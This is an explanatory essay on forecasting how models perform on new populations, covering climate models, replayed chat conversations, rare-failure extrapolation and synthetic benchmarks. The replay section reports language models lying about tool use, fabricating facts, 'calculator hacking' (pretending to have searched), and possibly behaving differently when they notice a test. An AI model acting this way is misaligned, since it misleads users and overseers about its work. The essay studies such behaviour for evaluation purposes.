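The forecasts had the right direction for temperature, but for rain a few models predicted almost no change or even a slight decrease in some regions. The models' ranking for rain was largely the same in both periods. For temperature, some models rose from near the bottom to near the top and others fell, so a good score on the past was not a reliable guide.

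Adding the simulated years 2080–2099 to the training data brought most warming forecasts to within 0.1 to 0.3 °C of the simulation and stabilized the temperature rankings. The test years then lay between two periods the models had seen. But nobody can observe 2080–2099 yet, so a model trained this way depends on the simulator being right about that period.

Failure in a simulated future is more informative than success. The coarse inputs in these tests were blurred copies of the simulated truth, and Rampal and colleagues expect larger errors when the inputs come from a separate global model. A method that fails under these easier conditions will probably fail in practice, but a successful method could still fail if the real climate changes in a way the simulator leaves out.

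### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers of language models have an unusually good substitute for future data, because they can see how people used the previous model a few weeks earlier. Williams and colleagues sample real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. Another model then labels the answers for unwanted behaviour, and the share with that behaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Unlike most of the earlier examples, which test the same model on changed cases, this method tests a new model and assumes that the cases will stay much the same.

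The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, without names or other identifying details. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after its release but before they looked at the results. These are 6 of the 20 behaviours, chosen here to show the range, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
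|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and in the wrong direction.

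Across three releases, the logarithms of forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. A forecast of no change can also correlate well, because common behaviours tend to stay common and rare ones rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for the no-change forecast. By the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, replay was closer than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours but not better on average.

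Replay was more useful when rates changed. It was closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For the nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes of that size. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right. The 13 changes are not independent, though. Replay got seven of the eight changes from the last two releases right, but so did an arbitrary rule predicting that every rate would reverse its last change.

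To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4. These include users' reactions to the new model, so comparing the two replays measures how much the change in conversations matters. The change mattered less than expected. Without the technical differences between the replay system and the real one, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is some evidence that users' reactions had a modest effect over one release, but it doesn't cover a model with new abilities, which people might use for entirely different things.

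Older conversations make worse forecasts. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, so its researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more.

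Replay also makes it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested, and noticing could change its behaviour. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

Programming agents are harder to replay because their commands change files, and the replies they get depend on those changes. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the replies. A third model, shown a real and an imitated session, at first judged the imitation to be the real one 11.6% of the time. That rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as random guessing, once the imitator had the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past replies and read-only access to network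 services.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. OpenAI considers traditional tests better than replay for rare but severe risks. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, who worked mainly at the AI company Anthropic, instead try to extrapolate from a small test.

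The same query can produce a harmless answer many times and a harmful one occasionally. Let p(x) be the probability that query x produces the unwanted behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words. This lets them calculate very small values of p(x) without waiting for a failure.

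Let Q(n) be the value of p(x) that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues transform the probabilities to ψ = −ln(−ln p) and assume that among the riskiest queries

ln(1/n) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Solving for Q(n) gives

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k), where k = −1/a and C is a constant.

Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Here is an invented example in which that factor is one half:

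| Riskiest query in | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

A developer who sent 1,000 such queries and read one answer to each would probably see no failures, yet the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that produces a failure one time in ten. The forecast is also sensitive to the few riskiest queries in the test. If the second measured value were 1 in 100,000, the last forecast would be about 1 in 90.

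Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test, and forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed values had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

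A developer may want to know how likely it is that at least one query will be riskier than some limit τ. For n independent queries, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives this as

1 − P(p(x) ≤ τ)ⁿ.

If one query in 10,000 exceeds the limit, the chance is 10% for 1,000 queries and 63% for 10,000.

Both calculations assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as those after release. This was true by design in the experiment, because one language model wrote all the queries for a substance from the same instructions. Real users may invent kinds of query that the test doesn't contain. They also share what they find, so a query that was one in 100,000 during testing could become common within days of someone posting it online.

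## When can a predicted trend be trusted although the predicted accuracy is wrong?

If the assumption behind a shifted test is wrong, the predicted accuracy is usually wrong too. Van Breugel and colleagues accept this for their generated test sets but add that "we can still provide insight into trends of different scenarios". The predicted trend is right if all the estimates are off by about the same amount, but it can be wrong if the estimate for one model or scenario is off by much more than another.

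### Which errors cancel

Let A(m, s) be the true accuracy of model m in scenario s, and e(m, s) the error in its estimate:

Â(m, s) = A(m, s) + e(m, s).

The estimated gap between two models in the same scenario is then

Â(1, s) − Â(2, s) = [A(1, s) − A(2, s)] + [e(1, s) − e(2, s)].

Any error that the two models share cancels when their predicted accuracies are compared. The predicted order is always right if the two errors differ by less than the true gap in accuracy. If they differ by more, the order is wrong whenever the difference favours the worse model. Similarly, when one model is compared across two scenarios, the predicted direction of change is right if the error changes by less than the true accuracy does.

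Suppose the clinic is considering a new candidate, model C, which is slightly better than model A on younger patients and worse on older ones. All figures are in per cent:

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic patients under 65 | 90 | 91 |
| Clinic patients over 65 | 70 | 66 |
| Whole clinic | 88 | 88.5 |
| Town, forecast | 80 | 78.5 |
| Town, if both models do 8 points worse on older patients than assumed | 76 | 74.5 |
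| Town, if A does 8 points worse and C only 2 | 76 | 77.5 |

C is the better model at the clinic, but A is forecast to do better in the town. If both models lose 8 points on the town's older patients, both forecasts are 4 points too high and A is still ahead. If A loses 8 points and C loses 2, the forecasts are 4 points and 1 point too high, and C is ahead instead. The average error is smaller in the second case (2.5 points against 4), so a small average error doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

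Both models might lose the same amount of accuracy if the town's older patients have more illnesses that are hard to tell apart. The losses would differ if A relied on a blood test that the town's laboratory performs differently and C did not use it. Errors in predicted accuracy are therefore more likely to cancel between models that use the same inputs in similar ways. But such models also tend to have similar accuracies, so even a small difference in these errors can reverse the models' predicted ranking.

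The forecast that A will be less accurate in the town than at the clinic is much safer than the forecast that A will beat C. A's accuracy would fall unless it was right on at least 86% of the town's older patients, 16 points more than assumed. C would beat A if A's unexpected loss of accuracy on older patients exceeded C's by more than 3 points.

The error doesn't cancel in that first forecast, though, because the clinic can measure A's accuracy on its own patients directly, and that figure doesn't share the forecast's error. If the true accuracy in the town is 76%, the predicted accuracy and the predicted fall are both off by 4 points. The predicted direction is right only because the fall is large compared with that error.

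The difference between two accuracy estimates can be right even when both estimates are wrong, because errors can cancel when both have the same flaw. If a generator makes every patient slightly too easy to diagnose, the tester can still estimate the effect of age by comparing accuracy on generated patients with the clinic's age mix to accuracy on generated patients with the town's. Comparing the town's generated patients with the clinic's real ones would confuse the generator's flaw with the effect of age.

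Even two forecasts made by the same method can have different errors. Suppose a second town has 30% of its patients over 65, so the forecast for model A there is 84%. If A is right on 62% of older patients in both towns, its true accuracy is 81.6% in the second town and 76% in the original one, and the forecast ranks the towns correctly. But if A is right on 55% of older patients in the second town and 72% in the original one, its true accuracies are 79.5% and 81%. The model is then more accurate in the town with more older patients, contrary to the forecast.

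### Scoring the models on the same cases

Estimates also contain sampling noise, but much of it cancels when models are compared on the same cases. An unusually easy batch of patients raises all the models' scores and has little effect on the gaps between them.

Suppose A and C disagree about whether the disease is present in 55 of the clinic's 1,000 patients:

| | Only A is right | Only C is right |
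|---|---|---|
| 900 younger patients | 18 | 27 |
| 100 older patients | 7 | 3 |

These counts match the accuracies above. If b is the share of cases in which only A is right and c the share in which only C is right, the standard error of the gap on n shared cases is

√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n].

The tester applies this formula to each age group and gives each group half the weight, because each makes up half the town. The standard error of the forecast gap is then 1.6 points, compared with 3.4 points if each model had been tested on its own sample of 1,000 clinic patients.

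But the forecast gap is only 1.5 points, too small for the data to show which model would do better, even if every assumption about the town is correct. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ten older patients on whom the models disagree. Testing both models on the same patients reduces the error due to chance, but it can't correct for differences between those patients and the town's.

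### Two artificial tests for drones

Several studies have checked whether artificial test cases rank models in the same order as real ones. Most compare artificial and real cases for the same task, so they don't show whether an artificial test can also predict the effect of a new population. But an artificial test that ranks models in the wrong order on a familiar task is unlikely to be reliable on an unfamiliar one.

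Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, ran two such comparisons with drone photographs. For the first, an image generator added debris to real aerial pictures of roads. People then checked the results and marked each piece of debris by hand. The second used artificial scenes such as illegal parking and water rescue, in which detectors had to find vehicles and pedestrians. The scores are F1 for debris and average precision for traffic, both out of 100:

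| Test | System | Real | Artificial | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.2 | 66.7 | −7.5 |
| Debris | Qwen3-VL | 54.2 | 44.3 | −9.9 |
| Debris | LocateAnything | 51.8 | 39.5 | −12.3 |
| Debris | Rex-Omni | 46.7 | 26.2 | −20.5 |
| Traffic | Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 | +5.92 |
| Traffic | RF-DETR | 19.13 | 39.12 | +19.99 |
| Traffic | YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 | +12.38 |
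| Traffic | YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 | +12.98 |

In the debris test, the systems ranked in the same order on artificial pictures as on real ones, although every score on the artificial pictures was too low. The errors varied widely but were larger for the weaker systems, which widened the gaps. Rex-Omni, for example, went from about 2 false alarms per real picture to 10 per artificial one. Its score was too low by 8.2 points more than LocateAnything's, while the real gap between the two was 5.1 points. If LocateAnything's error had been the larger one by 8.2 points, their order would have reversed.

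Gemini came first in all 10,000 random resamplings of both the real and the artificial pictures, so its lead is well established. The 76 real pictures were too few to determine the order of the other three systems.

In the traffic test, Faster R-CNN ranked first on real data but last on artificial data, which reversed three of the six pairs of models and gave a Kendall's tau of 0. The prediction errors differed between models by up to 14 points, while the models' real scores were all within 2.2 points of one another. A developer who followed the artificial test would have chosen RF-DETR and lost 1.3 points of real average precision, a fairly small loss. The researchers calculated no confidence intervals for this test, so some of the real gaps might be due to chance.

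The artificial traffic scenes also had few small objects. Zhi and colleagues compared them with real pictures of the same kinds of scene. In three of the five kinds, about 1% or less of the artificial objects were as small as the smallest quarter of the real ones. This could have removed an advantage of detectors that find small objects well, but the study didn't test that explanation.

### High correlations among faces and networks

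A larger comparison comes from face recognition, where models decide whether two photographs show the same person. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, scored 24 models on 12 sets of artificial faces and 7 established sets of real ones. One of their measures is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a model wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equal shares of pairs. The table shows how well five of the artificial sets agreed with the real ones on this measure, averaged over the real sets:

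| Artificial set | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Vec2Face | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| CemiFace | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.31 | −0.38 |

SynMulti-PIE has a fairly high Pearson correlation but is useless for ranking models. A few very weak models can produce this pattern. If one of the 24 models is far worse than the rest on both tests and the other 23 are in random order, the Pearson correlation can be close to 1, while the Spearman correlation would average only 0.12.

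More generally, if the models' true scores have a standard deviation of σ_true and the errors are unrelated to them and have a standard deviation of σ_error, the Pearson correlation is about

σ_true / √(σ_true² + σ_error²).

A wider spread of model quality therefore raises the correlation, as it did in the robot tests, and a tester can widen the spread by including some bad models.

Results from the two best sets support van Breugel and colleagues' remark. One strict measure is the share of genuine pairs a model rejects when its threshold is high enough to exclude every impostor. On this measure, scores on MorphFace differed from those on real faces by 24 points on average, yet the rank correlation was 0.79. That is about as high as could be expected, because the real sets' average rank correlations with one another were only 0.58 to 0.78.

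Agreement between real test sets is a useful standard for judging an artificial set, which cannot match every real set perfectly when the real sets disagree. That agreement may be a little high in this study, because three of the real sets share many of their photographs and a fifth is an extension of a fourth.

Neither a test set's intended purpose nor its realism reliably predicted its quality. SynMulti-PIE and ControlFace10k were designed for testing, whereas MorphFace and Vec2Face were made for training. CemiFace was closer to real photographs than Vec2Face by a standard measure of distance between image collections, but it ranked the models less well.

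The 24 models also provide less evidence than 24 unrelated ones would. Seven share a network design and differ in their artificial training data, and others are larger and smaller versions of one another. Some of the seven were trained on faces from generators that were also used to make test sets, which might help them on those sets.

Weak models also inflated the correlations in a study of networks. *GraphUniverse* (Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues, 2025) generated artificial networks of linked points to match the properties of five real datasets, then compared how nine kinds of model ranked on the artificial and real data. Two of the nine were simple baselines that almost always did worst. A test that put those two last and ordered the other seven at random would still have an average Spearman correlation of 0.53 with the real ranking.

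The researchers therefore repeated the comparison without the two baselines. Their method still had a positive correlation for all five datasets, but an older method, which generates a single network with average properties, now had negative correlations for about half of them. Other studies could easily run the same check by removing the obviously weak models.

The same study shows that a trend measured from one starting point may not hold from another. The researchers varied how often links joined points in the same group. For some models, a small increase lowered accuracy if such links had been rare in the training data and raised it if they had been moderately common. A tester who measured the effect in only one setting would have predicted the wrong direction for the other.

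### Tests written by a language model

Language models can now write test questions for other language models, which introduces another source of unequal errors. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. For each of four document collections, they compared about 100 questions from people with 100 written by GPT-4o.

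They first kept the language model fixed and varied the search settings, such as the number of passages retrieved (1, 5 or 10). On most measures, the four settings ranked in much the same order on the artificial questions as on the human questions. Kendall's tau averaged 0.84 for a measure based on matching words and 0.67 for one based on meaning. When they then kept the search fixed and compared up to five language models, the two sets of questions often gave different rankings, and tau was negative for some measures and collections.

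All the systems scored higher on the artificial questions, which tended to be simpler and more specific. In the search experiment, the same language model wrote every answer in a similar style, so the scores were probably too high by about the same amount in every setting. But language models differ in how they write, and a change in the questions may suit some more than others. GPT-4o was one of the models tested and may have had an advantage on questions it had written, but the study didn't measure this.

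The good result for search settings is also easier to get by chance than it looks. With only four settings, a random order has a tau of at least 0.67 one time in six. Retrieving more passages usually helped on both kinds of question, so guessing that more is better would also have worked well.

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) measured GPT-4's favouritism towards search engines built on GPT models. It used search engines from a 2023 competition, where both people and GPT-4 had judged the relevance of the results. In the paper's statistical model, replacing the human judgements with GPT-4's raised mean average precision, a common measure of search quality, by 0.069, and by a further 0.032 for systems built on GPT models.

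The 0.069 error is shared, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but the 0.032 favouritism can. If a GPT-based system were really 0.02 worse than a traditional one, GPT-4's judgements would make it look 0.012 better. If it were 0.1 worse, the favouritism wouldn't change the order.

On a second measure, which gives more credit for highly relevant results, the extra gain was only 0.018 and could have been due to chance. Systems that combined GPT with another language model, T5, got slightly lower scores from GPT-4 than expected on the first measure, so the bias isn't a simple preference for anything that contains GPT. The evidence comes from a single competition, and GPT-4 wrote only 18 of its 82 queries.

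The choice of question writer can matter even without favouritism. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had 13 language models write questions about the same texts. The table gives the rank correlation between results on these questions and on questions by people, for five of the sources:

| Who wrote the questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
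|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Five models' questions mixed | 0.91 | 0.61 |

GPT-4.1 mini wrote long questions whose details made the answers easier to find, and nearly every model scored close to 100% on its multiple-choice test. Such an easy test shrinks the gaps between models. If two models would score 60% and 80% on human-written questions but 98% and 99% on the generated ones, a few flawed questions can reverse their ranking.

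Mixing questions from several writers gave a good ranking for multiple-choice questions but only a moderately good one for open-ended questions. A tester without human-written questions to compare against couldn't have known that Gemma wrote the best open-ended questions.

The two researchers also tried to reproduce part of an established exam, MMLU-Pro, from textbooks. This time a model that wasn't among the 13 tested wrote the questions, which rules out the most direct source of bias, a model answering its own questions. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the new and original exams was 0.83. The researchers checked 120 of the questions by hand and found that 111 were well formed and had correct answers.

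### The ranking to beat

Testers can already rank models for a new population by the models' accuracy on the ordinary source test. A shifted test helps them choose a model only if it improves on that ranking, which can be surprisingly hard.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared source and target accuracy for a wide range of models on tasks that included recognising everyday objects, classifying satellite images and identifying wild animals. On a graph of target accuracy against source accuracy, the models lay close to a rising line. Models with higher source accuracy generally had higher target accuracy, even though target accuracy could be much lower than source accuracy. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image distortions and for a set of tissue images.

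A shifted test's high rank correlation is therefore unimpressive if source accuracy has one just as high. In the invented four-model example that introduced the scoring measures, the shifted test had a Kendall's tau of 0.67, compared with 0.33 for source accuracy. The two rankings differed on only one of the six pairs of models. The shifted test ordered that pair correctly, and all of its added value for choosing a model came from it.

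Few of the studies above report this comparison. For faces, testing on existing real photographs ranks models about as well as testing on the best artificial sets. The main benefit of MorphFace and Vec2Face is therefore avoiding the need to collect pictures of real people. The study doesn't show that they make better predictions.

A tester can also use the line to predict the level of accuracy without target labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often two neural networks give the same answer, which requires only unlabelled cases. They found that when accuracy in the source and target follows a line, agreement does too. The two lines are nearly the same in ordinary cases, so a tester can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy.

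Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 80% of source cases and 60% of target cases, and another pair on 90% and 75%. The line through these points is

target = 1.5 × source − 60.

A network with a source accuracy of 88% should then have a target accuracy of about 72%. Baek and colleagues report that their method beat earlier ones, even for some shifts where accuracy didn't follow a line. But a forecast read directly from a rising line always ranks the models in their source order, so it could never show that A overtakes C in the town.

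### When the better model becomes the worse one

The ranking of A and C reverses because C is more accurate on younger patients and A on older ones. Given the clinic's accuracies, A is ahead wherever more than 20% of patients are over 65. We can't tell whether such reversals are rare without knowing what kinds of shift the usual benchmarks contain.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass they stand on and camels by the sand. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps on the source data but needn't hold elsewhere. Suppose 95% of the animals in the source pictures stand on their usual ground, and a model that uses only the animal's appearance is right 90% of the time on any set of pictures. A model that uses only the ground is then right on 95% of the source pictures.

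| Animals on their usual ground | Ground model | Animal model |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (source) | 95% | 90% |
| 92% | 92% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |

A benchmark with the mild shift in the second row would suggest that source accuracy is a good guide. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most popular benchmarks are like this. They derive conditions under which a shifted test can reliably reveal dependence on spurious correlations, and show that source and target accuracy shouldn't have a strong positive correlation on such a test, although they do on most leading benchmarks.

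Widely used benchmarks can contain harmful shifts that overall accuracy hides, which weakens the argument that benchmarks contain few such shifts because they are rare in practice. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the target data of these benchmarks for groups of cases in which models with higher source accuracy did worse. They found such groups in benchmarks where accuracy appeared to follow the line overall, and some made up more than half of the target data.

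A search through many groups can find odd ones by chance, much as a search for the worst shift can exploit noise. The cases within these groups had something recognisable in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The clinic's older patients are such a group, since C is more accurate overall but less accurate on them. If such a group is small in the benchmark but large where the model is used, the benchmark's line will predict higher accuracy for the wrong model.

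Other work shows that the line can bend or even slope downwards. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that wrong labels combined with irrelevant input features can make the correlation between source and target accuracy negative. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compared accuracy on different subpopulations and found a moon-shaped curve when the data contained a spurious correlation. Agreement between models then followed a higher curve than accuracy, so a tester who used agreement to estimate accuracy would tend to overestimate it. Two models that have learned the same misleading pattern can agree and both be wrong.

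This is a problem for methods that use only unlabelled target cases. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested many such methods, including average thresholded confidence and difference of confidences, and found that they failed when subpopulations shifted and the data had a strong spurious correlation. The researchers then ran five of the methods on subpopulations without a strong spurious correlation, using a collection of pictures in different styles. These methods no longer failed, and their average rank correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79.

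The easier alternatives to source accuracy seem to be least reliable when source accuracy itself is most likely to be misleading. A test that deliberately breaks the suspected pattern, such as edited X-rays that show a chest drain but no collapsed lung, is more likely to reveal that the models will swap ranks, but the tester has to guess the pattern first.

### Labelling only the disagreements

If the town can supply a few diagnoses, it can check directly whether A or C is more accurate. It only needs to diagnose patients on whom the two models disagree, because the other patients don't affect the difference in accuracy.

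Suppose the town sends 1,000 records, half from patients over 65, and the models disagree as often in each age group as they did at the clinic. They would then disagree on 75 patients. If the forecast is right, A should be correct on about 45 of these and C on about 30, which gives the predicted gap of 1.5 points. Diagnosing those 75 patients would show which model is more accurate on all 1,000, but not whether either model's accuracy is closer to 80% or 70%.
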